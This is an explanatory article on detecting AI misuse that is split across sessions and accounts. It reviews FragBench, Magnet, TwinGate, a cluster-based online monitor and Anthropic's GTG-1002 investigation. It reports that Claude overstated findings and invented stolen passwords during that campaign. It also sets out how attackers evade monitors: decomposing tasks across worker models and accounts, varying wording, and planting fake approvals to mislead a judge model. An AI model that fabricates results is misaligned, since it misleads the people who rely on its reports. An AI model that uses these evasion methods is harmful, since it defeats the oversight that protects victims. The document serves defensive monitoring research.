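The scoring method can explain this. For each campaign, the researchers counted only that campaign's malicious events but all the harmless events in the test, so every campaign's score includes all the false alarms. The next table uses invented numbers for a detector that catches 90% of malicious events and raises 500 false alarms.

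| | Malicious events | Hits | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large campaign | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 500 | 0.84 |
| Small campaign | 20 | 18 | 2 | 500 | 0.07 |
| All campaigns together | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.94 |

The detector recognises both campaigns equally well, yet the small one gets a very low score. Mehta and colleagues likewise attribute the low scores to sample size and note that Operation Dream Job has only 16 fragments in the released data. A score of 0.063 therefore shows that anyone searching for those few events would have to check a great many false alarms, but it doesn't show that the detector missed most of the campaign.

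*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a false positive rate below 10% instead of F1, because F1 changes with the proportion of harmful cases in the test, and real misuse is rare. FragBench doesn't report a false positive rate, but we can estimate one from its accuracy, the share of all events classified correctly. On Operation Dream Job, the best model's accuracy was 94.7%. Almost all events in that comparison are harmless, so the model must have wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless events.

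At that error rate, a harmless chain of 20 events has about a 66% chance of causing at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. The real figure is probably lower because errors within a chain tend to coincide, and a provider could lower it further by setting a stricter threshold for chains. But the published scores are all for single events, so they don't measure how many innocent users the detector would flag.

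The harmless data is a bigger problem. The attack records came from an agent running real commands in the test environment, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the harmless records, including the results of commands that nobody had run. A classifier could therefore score well by learning to tell real records from invented ones, without learning anything about attacks.

The researchers knew about this risk and tried to reduce it. In their first attempt, the harmless sessions were all unrelated to each other, which made them almost trivial to tell apart from the attacks. They then generated chains of related harmless sessions, matched the typical sizes of files and tool results, and added errors such as missing files. They say other differences may remain and leave a full check to future work. Even the simple classifiers did well, which could mean that fragmented attacks have a strong signature, or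 that the records still differ in some way unrelated to the attacks. A convincing test would use records of engineers' real work.

The detector had also probably trained on other variants of the campaigns in its test. Mehta and colleagues kept each sample's events entirely in either the training data or the test data, but they didn't hold back whole campaigns. The detector's scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a campaign that wasn't in its training data.

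### Magnet's inventory of capabilities

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman built after their experiments with splitting tasks, keeps a checklist for each user. For each attack they want to catch, experts list the components, which Isak and Dressman call capabilities. Phishing might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a page.

After each session, Magnet gives the assistant's output, but not the user's messages, to a language model. The model returns a string of zeros and ones with one position for each capability on the list. A one means that the session produced that capability. Magnet leaves out the user's messages because an attacker can easily invent a respectable reason for a request, and a login page works the same way whatever reason was given.

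Magnet merges the strings with bitwise OR, which puts a one in each position where at least one string has a one. For example, 1000 OR 0010 gives 1010. Repeated capabilities and sessions that produce no capabilities don't change the merged string. Magnet flags the user once the merged string contains a set fraction of the capabilities needed for any one attack.

This gives an analyst a clear explanation, such as "this user has four of the five components of a phishing attack". The drawback is that once Magnet marks a component as present, it stays marked. A web developer may build a login page in March, write code for sending emails in June and ask about hosting in October. The longer an honest customer uses the service, the more components Magnet marks. FragBench has the opposite problem in its proposed deployment, where old edges expire, so it could miss a campaign that moves slowly enough.

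Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judges each session separately. The other picks the 20 messages in a user's history that most resemble descriptions of harmful capabilities, then uses a model to give a single verdict on them. The second detector is adapted from the buffer in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, which could hold 50 entries. All three detectors used the same language model for their judgements.

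| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If that is right, Magnet caught 126 attacks with six false alarms, and the detector that uses a compressed history caught 121 with seven. The detector that reads sessions separately caught only 75, which is good evidence that remembering a user's earlier sessions helps. Magnet's five extra attacks are only weak evidence that its way of remembering them is better than a compressed history.

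The harmless scenarios combined ordinary ChatGPT conversations from a public collection with failed attacks. Few of the ordinary users are likely to have been penetration testers or system administrators, whose work looks most like an intrusion, so Magnet might raise more false alarms among business customers. A provider may also want to catch people whose attacks fail, but flagging them counts as a mistake in this test.

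The F1 of 84.0% also depends on half the scenarios being attacks. If only one user in 10,000 were an attacker, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 0.4%. Six false alarms are too few to estimate the false positive rate reliably, but F1 would still fall drastically at any similar rate.

Isak and Dressman argue that compression loses important fragments when the history is full of harmless sessions. Their experiment doesn't support this very well, because adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors. Duplicate messages had more effect. The researchers repeated the messages from one session in each of 100 attacks to see whether the copies would crowd other evidence out of the buffer.

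| Copies of one session | Recall, compressed history | Recall, Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

With only 100 attacks, differences of a few points mean little, and the compressed history did better at 15 copies. The drop at 20 copies is more believable because the buffer holds 20 messages, so the copies could fill it. Removing near-identical messages before choosing the top 20 would probably help a lot. Magnet is steadier, but its recall still moved between 62% and 73%, although in theory the copies shouldn't have affected it at all. This may be because the language model didn't always tick the same boxes for the same session.

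### Who writes the list

Magnet's list of capabilities determines what it can detect. Isak and Dressman want subject-matter experts to write the list, a process they compare to the way MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue breaks intrusions into techniques. The experts must decide how specific to make each item. "Writes a script" would apply to nearly every programmer on the service, while "writes a script that exports this brand of database" would miss an attacker exporting a different brand. They also have to set the threshold. In the published version, every capability has equal weight, so drafting an email counts as much as building a page that steals passwords.

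If nobody has listed an attack, Magnet can catch it only by accident. A new kind of fraud might share enough components with phishing to be flagged as phishing. An attack made of unfamiliar components would match nothing on the checklist, however many sessions it took. Isak and Dressman say Magnet shares this limitation with security software that recognises only known signatures. They suggest that future systems could propose new lists automatically.

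The 336 scenarios don't measure how serious this gap is, because the researchers had worked out the components of their phishing and incendiary-device attacks in advance, and real operators may divide their work differently. Brown and colleagues' buffer doesn't need a list of components, but its first classifier needs some criterion for what makes a prompt suspicious, and FragBench learns from the campaigns in its training data. All three detectors therefore depend to some extent on what their designers already know about attacks.

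### The freight campaign on one account and on two

Suppose an expert describes data theft with five capabilities: a profile of the target's software, a notice to its staff, a list of its administrators, a database export and a scheduled upload. Magnet flags any user who has four of them. The attacker sends the six requests in six sessions under one account.

| Session | What it produces | Session's string | Account's merged string |
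|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary of the company's software | 10000 | 10000 |
| 2 | Known flaws in its web application | 10000 | 10000 |
| 3 | Notice to staff | 01000 | 11000 |
| 4 | List of administrators | 00100 | 11100 |
| 5 | Database export | 00010 | 11110 |
| 6 | Scheduled upload | 00001 | 11111 |

The second session adds no new capability because the expert treated software and its flaws as one. After the fifth session, the account has four of the five capabilities, and Magnet flags it. The provider can then step in before the model writes the upload script.

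Timing matters because data theft can't be undone. Pramod and colleagues therefore give a monitor credit only if its first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. On decomposed attacks, the best of their monitors distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.95, but all of them were poor at raising the first alarm within that interval. Their transcripts are single conversations, and the timing may well be harder for a detector that has to wait for evidence from several sessions.

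The company's own system administrator could also trigger the alarm. Over a year, they might write to staff about passwords, review administrator rights, export the database and schedule backups. The merged string would be 01111, which also has four of the five bits set. Magnet's string doesn't record whose database it was or whether the user had permission to access it, so an analyst would have to look at the sessions themselves and what the provider knows about the customer.

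Now suppose the attacker uses two accounts. The attacker runs sessions 1 to 4 on the first, which ends with 11100, or three capabilities, and sessions 5 and 6 on the second, which ends with 00011, or two. Neither account reaches four, so Magnet flags neither, even though the attacker has received the same answers as before. Merging the two strings would give 11111, but Magnet merges only sessions with the same user ID. Lowering the threshold to three would flag the first account, but it would also flag the administrator sooner, along with anyone else who had done any three of these ordinary jobs.

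Isak and Dressman assume the attacker doesn't spread work over several accounts. They suggest that future detectors could group capabilities by something harder to acquire in bulk, such as a payment method, a device or an IP address. The calculation would stay the same, but the merged string would describe everyone who shared that item. With a company card, for example, Magnet could combine one employee's staff notice with another's database export and a third's backup script, and flag the company even though nobody there had done anything unusual. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker can create as many accounts as they like, and its monitor looks for related requests across all of the provider's users.

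## Detectors that compare requests across all accounts

Magnet merges only sessions that share a user ID. The online monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* looks for related requests across all accounts, and two other research groups published alternatives in 2026. This is difficult because a detector must pick out a few fragments of an attack from every customer's requests, not just one user's.

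### An attack spread over many workers

The researchers first built an attack for their online monitor to catch. A supervisor model knows the whole goal, divides it into small jobs and gives each job to a separate worker model that sees only a short context. The goals came from hacking exercises, many of which require the solver to recover a hidden string of text. In one example, some workers search a recording of network traffic, others read or run a script, and the supervisor combines their answers. Each job looks like ordinary engineering work. A standard monitor, which scores one context at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier attacks by agents.

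The supervisor gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, solved none of ten hard exercises alone. With ten GPT-5.2 workers and disguised jobs, it solved about 37%. A stronger supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90% both alone and with workers given disguised jobs. The percentages are rough because there were only ten exercises, but they suggest that this kind of attack mainly helps an operator whose own model is too weak to do the job but good enough to divide it up.

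### From a request to a cluster

The online monitor starts by scoring how harmful a request looks in its own conversation. It also turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If a request to export a database has the embedding (1, 0) and a request to compress the exported tables has (0.96, 0.28), their similarity is 0.96. If a request for a pasta recipe has the embedding (0, 1), its similarity to the export request is 0.

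The monitor then places the request in a cluster, a group of requests with similar embeddings that may come from any number of accounts. To do this, it compares the new embedding with the centre of each cluster. A service with ten million stored requests in 50,000 clusters would need 50,000 comparisons for each new request, instead of the ten million needed to check every earlier request. This makes it practical to update the clusters "online", meaning as requests arrive.

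Each cluster keeps extracts from its most suspicious conversations. The monitor gathers these from the matching cluster and related ones, removes duplicates and puts the most suspicious first. This is much like the buffer of 30 suspicious requests tested in an earlier study, also led by first author Davis Brown, except that each buffer covers a topic instead of a user.

The monitor asks a language model to judge the evidence only if the request or its cluster has become suspicious enough, and most requests don't reach this step. The model receives a summary of the cluster and the extracts, each with a harm score and a session ID. The researchers instruct it to treat similar offensive steps in several sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one. They also tell it not to refuse people merely for mentioning vulnerabilities or bug bounties, and not to obey anything written in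 the extracts. The model returns a harm score and a decision to allow or deny the request.

Two of the freight campaign's six requests might reach the judge. The database export and the nightly upload might both name the freight company's files, which could put them in the same cluster or in neighbouring ones. The notice to staff would probably be grouped with thousands of other notices about passwords. In the researchers' examples, many of the workers' jobs mention the same file, which makes them easier to group. The researchers accept that clustering helps only when the fragments leave enough repeated, related evidence.

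### What the online monitor caught

The tests used simulated data-centre traffic with 10 or 100 harmless items for every harmful one. Recall is measured over whole attack campaigns, and the false positive rate over single conversations.

| Harmless items per harmful one | Online monitor | Standard monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Recall up to 87.2%, false positive rate 2.35% to 3.09% | Recall 75.0%, false positive rate 2.72% |
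| 100, stricter threshold | Recall 65.8%, false positive rate 1.47% | Recall 55%, false positive rate 1.47% |
| 100, looser threshold | Recall 85.0%, false positive rate 4.30% | Recall 85.0%, false positive rate 9.01% |

Comparing conversations clearly helped in every row. But the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a real service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each malicious one.

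The researchers also measured time to detection, the number of harmful steps an attacker completes before the monitor flags the campaign. Because an average would hide the slow cases, they reported TTD90 and TTD99, the number of steps within which a monitor flags 90% and 99% of the campaigns it catches. At the looser threshold, the online monitor's TTD99 was 25.4 steps, about 30% lower than the 37.2 steps of a standard monitor that caught only 68.3% of campaigns. An attacker who needs only a couple of dozen steps could still finish before being flagged.

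The added delay is negligible for about 99% of requests. The remaining 1% or so may have to wait while the language model reads the extracts. On a service with ten million requests a day, that would be about 100,000 requests. Penetration testers and malware analysts would be affected more often than most customers, because they are more likely to write something that looks suspicious.

Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They found that varying the wording and file names could scatter one attack over neighbouring clusters and delay the review, so the researchers changed the monitor to match each request to a set of related clusters instead of one. Ambiguous examples also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms.

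The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which attackers planted fake approvals and classifier results in their text to mislead the judge. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to detect. People who find a promising jailbreak tend to try variants of it, often under a new user ID, and the variants end up in the same cluster. The flagging rate kept rising as related activity built up across sessions, but soon levelled off within a single conversation.

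### TwinGate

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a harder case, in which the service has no reliable information about who sends a request and can use only the text. Its detector uses two encoders, small models that produce embeddings, instead of a language model as judge. It decides by looking up the single closest earlier request.

The first encoder represents the ordinary meaning of the text. If a new request is almost the same as an earlier one, TwinGate copies the earlier verdict. Otherwise, it uses the second encoder, which represents what the request might be for. If the request is close enough to even one earlier request on this measure, TwinGate blocks it; if not, TwinGate lets it through. In both cases, TwinGate stores the two embeddings and the verdict for later comparisons.

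An ordinary encoder could not do the second job, because fragments of one plan may have very different subjects. In one of the paper's examples, a plan to burn down a house for the insurance money turns into questions about overloaded circuits, old wiring and the thermal properties of cables. Sun and colleagues therefore trained the second encoder on fragments that they knew belonged together. For a malicious fragment with one sibling, meaning another fragment of the same plan, the training minimises this loss:

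loss = −log( e^(s/τ) / sum of e^(sⱼ/τ) )

Here s is the request's similarity to its sibling, and sⱼ is its similarity to request j. The sum runs over all the other requests in the training batch, including the sibling. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1, the sibling's similarity is 0.6, and two harmless requests have similarities of 0.5 and 0.2. The fraction is 0.72 and the loss is 0.33. If training raises the sibling's similarity to 0.9 and lowers both harmless ones to 0.1, the loss falls almost to zero. Harmless requests appear only in the sum, so training pushes them away from the malicious ones without pulling them towards each other. When Sun and colleagues clustered the harmless requests as well, performance collapsed.

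The data contained about 3.62 million requests and 8,681 malicious goals. The goals came from general safety benchmarks, not specifically from cybersecurity. Every goal in the test was new to the encoder. TwinGate caught just over 76% of them with a false positive rate below 0.2%. At the same recall, a monitor with a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate almost 100 times as high.

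"Caught" here means that TwinGate blocked at least one fragment. The first fragment normally gets through because it has no siblings in the database. On average, the first block came at position 2.65, after the attacker had received about 1.65 answers. Requiring more than one matching neighbour makes TwinGate more cautious but slower.

| Neighbours required | Recall | Average position of the first block |
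|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

TwinGate's false positive rate of 0.2% is lower than the online monitor's, but the two aren't comparable because TwinGate's is measured per request and the online monitor's per conversation. At TwinGate's rate, a customer who sends 100 harmless requests has about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. An error can also spread, because anyone who later sends nearly the same request gets the same verdict.

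The higher traffic on a real service is another reason to expect more false positives. TwinGate acts on the closest match in its history, and a larger history makes a close match more likely. The test set was about a tenth of the 3.62 million requests. With a hundred times as much traffic, more harmless requests would have a match within the threshold, unless the provider made the threshold stricter and accepted lower recall.

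Memory also limits these detectors. TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, and 99% of them took less than 300 milliseconds. One of those processors can store about six million requests, so at full speed it would fill up in just under an hour. Sun and colleagues deal with this by merging similar entries and dropping the ones that have gone longest without a match. Detection held up well when the database could hold only a quarter of all requests, even with an attacker's fragments spaced as far apart as possible, but deteriorated badly when the database could hold only a tenth.

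TwinGate also did well against an attacker who adapts. An automated attack succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. Rewording every fragment raised this to 16%, and an attacker with a full copy of the encoder reached 18%. Repeated attempts didn't help much, because failed attempts stay in the database and give TwinGate more to match.

### Retrieving the rest of the task

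*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a trained encoder like TwinGate's with a language model. For each new request, the encoder retrieves the earlier requests most likely to serve the same task. The language model then infers what task the requests would support together and labels it as harmful or benign. The paper's example is a seller of fake concert tickets, who might ask about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, resale sites and photos for online listings. A normal search engine would be unlikely to group these requests.

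The encoder has only 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When another model had reworded the requests, the encoder's first ten results included 64.9% of a request's siblings, compared with 58.8% for a general-purpose encoder more than 25 times as large. Training on shared purpose seems to matter more here than size.

When Llama-3.1-8B was the judge, increasing the number of retrieved requests from one to five raised recall from 49.5% to 76.5%, while precision slipped from 92.9% to 91.2%. Liao and colleagues also gave the judge five requests that they knew came from the same task. Recall rose only to 77.5%, so most of the remaining errors come from the judge or from fragments that don't reveal enough. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, had higher precision but caught only 58.5% of harmful tasks.

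These results depend on having the whole collection to search. Liao and colleagues removed one fragment at a time and searched for its siblings among all the rest, including fragments that a real attacker would not have sent yet. A provider reviewing last month's logs could search this way. In live traffic, the first few fragments would have few or no siblings to find, as in TwinGate's test.

Liao and colleagues also hid the fragments among 50,000 real user requests. The closest match still belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time. Adding 24 competing tasks lowered this to 91.0%, and adding five lookalikes from other tasks for each fragment lowered it to 77.2%. For harmful fragments, the rate in the hardest condition was only 51.3% to 62.2%, depending on the encoder. Ordinary traffic is therefore less of a problem than nearly identical requests made for different reasons.

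| Design | What it retrieves | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Online monitor | The most suspicious extracts from clusters on the same subject | A language model judges them, if suspicion is high enough |
| TwinGate | The closest earlier request, first by meaning and then by inferred purpose | It copies the verdict on a near-duplicate, or blocks a request whose purpose is close to an earlier one's |
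| Intent-aligned retrieval | A few earlier requests that may serve the same task | A language model infers the task and labels it |

### One operator or many people with the same job

Suppose a security company announces a flaw in a web application that many freight companies use. That afternoon, hundreds of administrators ask an AI service whether their version is affected, how to test it and which accounts an intruder could have reached. The requests are similar, somewhat suspicious and spread over many sessions. The attacker in the freight campaign might have sent some of them, but the cluster would look much the same without those.

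None of the three designs can determine from the text whether several requests come from the same operator. If one account asks for the export script, another for the upload script and a third for the list of administrators, one operator may be collecting all three answers, or three strangers may each be doing their job. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* argues that this limit applies to every monitor that sees only the service's side of the exchange. Its tests of TwinGate and an adapted version of the online monitor, against accounts that the service could not link, gave far less encouraging results than the original tests.

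The original tests provide little evidence of how often this error would occur. In the two-month exercise, six people used all 1,159 user IDs, so similar attacks under different IDs did come from the same few people. TwinGate's harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and conversations, in which few people are likely to have needed the exact pieces that an attacker needed. A fairer test would include many matched benign requests, in which harmless users ask for the same functionality as attackers.

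TwinGate is probably the most likely of the three to block someone wrongly, because it can block a request based on a single neighbour and no model reads the two requests together. In the other designs, a judge could notice that the requests are about different companies. Even so, Liao and colleagues warn that their method may combine unrelated people's requests into a task that looks harmful and block someone who did nothing wrong.

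A provider can reduce the problem by adding the evidence that these designs leave out. It could check whether any accounts in a cluster share a payment card, a private server or an instruction file. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, the same matches between accounts were far stronger evidence once the provider searched only accounts that had already raised an alert. A cluster can narrow the search in the same way.

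### Ten million sessions a day

To estimate how many alerts a provider would have to check this way, suppose a service has ten million sessions a day, 100 of them malicious. Its monitor flags 90% of the malicious sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones, a far lower false positive rate than the online monitor had in the tests above.

- Malicious sessions flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Harmless sessions flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
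- Share of alerts that are real: 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

About one alert in 112 is real. The online monitor's false positive rate of 1.47% would produce about 147,000 false alarms a day, so even if it caught all 100 malicious sessions, only about one alert in 1,470 would be real.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models predict unethical behavior by agents, calls this problem the base-rate fallacy. It assumes that 8% of cases are bad, which is 8,000 times the rate in this example, and still finds no model that balances misses and false alarms well enough for real use.

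*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives figures for a related task, spotting agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector with an AUC of 0.879 still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If 0.1% of cases were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

The detector's precision also depended on the kind of harmless case. At the 2% rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks. A provider that monitors cybersecurity requests should expect many of these harder cases.

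Suppose the provider runs a second check on the 10,090 flagged sessions, also with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps 81 of the 90 malicious sessions and about 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. The share of flagged sessions that are malicious rises from 0.9% to about 45%.

This works because the second check is independent of the first. A second language model reading the same extracts would probably flag many of the same harmless requests. If it repeated 30% of the first monitor's false alarms, 3,000 would remain.

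| Checks | Malicious sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| With an independent second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| With a second check that shares 30% of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |

The best candidates for a second check therefore use evidence other than the request's wording, such as payment records or the servers that the code contacts. Even these aren't perfectly independent of the first check, because security professionals may set off both while doing legitimate work.

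The second check loses nine detections, but that may matter less than it seems, because the provider needs to catch only one session in a campaign to start an investigation. Suppose the 100 malicious sessions belong to 20 campaigns with five sessions each. Each session has a 19% chance of escaping at least one of the checks. If those chances are independent, all five sessions escape in about one campaign in 4,000. Sessions from one campaign probably resemble each other, so the real risk of missing a whole campaign is higher.

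False alerts do much less harm in triage, where alerts decide what people review first, than in automatic blocking. If the first monitor blocked every session it flagged, it would interrupt about 10,000 harmless sessions a day. If it sent them all to analysts who spent five minutes on each, the provider would need about 105 people working eight-hour days. With the independent second check, the remaining 181 alerts would take two people about 15 hours in total. More than half of those alerts would still be false, which is acceptable for a review queue but too unreliable a basis for closing accounts.

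Pramod and colleagues' benchmark limits false positives to 10%, which would allow a million false alarms a day on this service. Liao and colleagues describe their method as a tool for monitoring and triage, and leave each provider to set the rules for acting on its output.

Triage has a serious drawback, which is delay. If an analyst doesn't open the alert until the next morning, the attacker may already have stolen the freight company's database. In the meantime, the provider could use a milder automatic response, such as delaying the upload or asking the customer for proof of authorisation. An honest engineer would then be held up for an hour but keep their account, and an attacker would have to answer the provider's question before getting the last script.

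## How investigators get from one account to a whole operation

An alert points an analyst to one suspicious session or account. The freight company's attacker has three accounts, so an analyst who closes the first without looking for others leaves two active. Finding them is mostly investigative work, which providers have only partly described.

### Where a case starts

Some cases start without an alert. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a large group of accounts belonging to North Korean IT workers who had got remote jobs under false identities. Anthropic found these accounts through public reporting, then expanded the list with intelligence that partners shared privately. In another case, a Chinese operator attacked Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases over nine months. Anthropic found this operator through ad hoc threat hunting, in which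 analysts search the logs on their own initiative. In a third case, Anthropic used Clio, a privacy-preserving tool that analyses how people use Claude, to find a Russian-speaking malware developer.

Investigators can start as early as registration. When a North Korean group opened four accounts in October 2024, Anthropic's automated checks banned two of them before anyone had sent a prompt. The group had used IP addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already published.

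An outside report usually comes with indicators that the analyst can search for immediately, but a classifier's alert comes with a conversation, and the analyst has to work out what in it is worth searching for.

### From the first account to the next

The analyst first has to confirm that the account is malicious, because every later link depends on that finding. This is difficult when the user claims to be authorised. A criminal Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002 gave Claude Code an instruction file in which he claimed to test networks under official support contracts. But he also had Claude write ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000, which an authorised tester has no reason to send to a client.

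Suppose the alert in the freight case comes from the account that makes backups. The freight company tells the analyst that it hired nobody to export its database. The upload script sends the files to a private server, so the analyst searches all other accounts for the server's address and finds it in two. One is the helpdesk account, whose notice to staff links to a page on that server. The other belongs to a security researcher who had pasted in the address and asked what it was. The analyst clears the researcher after seeing that a blog had published the address the day before the researcher asked about it.

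In the helpdesk account, investigators then find an indicator that the first account didn't have, a long private instruction file. Searching for that file leads them to the last of the three accounts, the consultant's, which the search for the server's address had missed.

Errors build up in a chain like this. If each link has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, an account two links away from the first has about a 90% chance of belonging to the operator, and one five links away has about a 77% chance. An analyst can reduce these errors by comparing each new account with everything confirmed so far, not just with the account that led to it. In the freight case, the consultant's research into the same company's web application would be a good second reason to include that account.

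The next table compares this sequence with what providers have published. The order of the steps is itself partly an inference.

| Step | What providers have documented |
|---|---|
| Open a case | Several routes, including classifiers, outside reports and threat hunting |
| Confirm the first account | Evidence of harm in individual cases, but no general standard of proof |
| Extract its indicators | Anthropic says it collects technical indicators and shares them with partners |
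| Search other accounts | Anthropic has tools that compare indicators from outside with activity on its platform; searches that start from a banned account are an inference |
| Test each new link | Almost nothing, so this step is an inference |
| Compare with outside reports | Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe doing this |
| Attribute | Types of evidence and, in some cases, a level of confidence |
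| Decide that the map is complete | No published rule |

Investigators can also use outside evidence to tell whether an operator has used what the model wrote. In the Russian-speaking developer's case, malware samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. People in Russia, Ukraine and the UK had submitted them, which Anthropic took as a sign that the malware might be in active use.

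### When to stop searching

The simplest stopping rule is to continue until new searches return only accounts investigators have already found. This can fail if the operator has another group of accounts that shares no searchable indicator with the first.

Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see, and their method gives a rough estimate here. Suppose a search for the private server finds 12 of an operator's accounts, a search for the instruction file finds 10, and 8 accounts appear in both. If the searches are independent:

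estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The searches have found 14 different accounts, so about one is probably missing. But the searches are unlikely to be fully independent. An operator who sets up accounts in batches may use both the server and the file for some batches and neither for others, which makes the overlap larger than chance would produce and the estimate too low. The method is therefore better at showing that accounts are missing than at showing that all of them have been found.

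The provider also has to decide whether to act before it has identified the whole operation. If it closes accounts right away, it stops the harm they are doing, but the operator learns that someone is watching. If it waits, it may find more accounts while victims lose more data. In the Vietnamese case, Anthropic mentions additional monitoring and sharing intelligence with the authorities, but no ban. In its best-known case, Anthropic closed accounts throughout the investigation.

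### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 was a 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it, while banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. The investigators confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

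The operators had built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for flaws or testing stolen passwords, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The framework tracked each attack and combined results from many sessions, so no agent needed the whole plan. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attacks because the activity was sustained.

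Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave more details when he testified before Congress in December 2025. In his written statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he says that one of the company's automated systems set off a human investigation. These systems include classifiers and YARA rules, which search for specified patterns of text or bytes, but he doesn't say which kind raised the alarm. Anthropic detected the operation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. The investigation took another ten days, so investigators finished mapping the operation up to about 24 days after that first activity, though the operators were losing accounts for part of that time.

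Graham also says the attackers created a network of many accounts and, through them, used separate instances of the model to carry out parts of attacks on different targets. They reached the service through an obfuscation network they controlled, a set of relays that hides where traffic comes from.

Anthropic has disclosed little else about the links between the accounts. Neither the report nor Graham's statement explains how many accounts there were, how investigators got from one to the next, how many innocent customers came under suspicion, or why the investigators believed after ten days that they had found the whole operation.

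Several features of the campaign could have helped link its accounts. Shared use of a relay network controlled by one group is much better evidence than shared use of a commercial VPN, if investigators can recognise the network's addresses. The agents also recorded discovered services and stolen passwords in structured files, which let operators hand work over and resume it later. If a session under one account continued from a file written under another, it would be hard to explain the two accounts as unrelated. The custom servers that connected Claude to hacking tools may have left similar traces. Anthropic doesn't confirm that it used any of these links, but it says that its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data and that it is developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations.

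Investigators need to check the logs because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. A session that ends with a list of stolen passwords is therefore weak evidence of a theft. To confirm it, an investigator can look for the target's responses in the tool results or ask the affected organisation. These false reports also make victims harder to count. The figure of "about 30" refers to organisations the operators targeted, most of which they failed to enter.

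Anthropic first wrote in its news post that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. A person couldn't type that fast, so the corrected figure is good evidence of automation. It is poor evidence of an attack, though, because ordinary business software could easily send requests at the same rate.

### Who was behind the accounts

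Attribution, or identifying the operator, is separate from determining whether the accounts belong together. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Graham's evidence included technical details of the relay network, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and activity that followed Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays.

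Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gives a similar list in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*: the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and overlapped with earlier state-sponsored groups in its infrastructure and behaviour. The framework stopped at several points for a person to approve the next step, which may explain why such an automated operation still showed office hours.

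As with Gamaredon, working hours and holidays do little to identify a particular team. The overlaps with earlier groups may be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published them, and Klein said he couldn't reveal everything. MITRE is more cautious and describes the operator in its catalogue as a "likely China nexus espionage actor". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for such a group to use a major American model when a private one would have carried less risk of detection. She suggested that the group may have wanted people to notice. The simpler explanation, which Graham thought likely, is that Claude was better at the work.

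### The missing indicators

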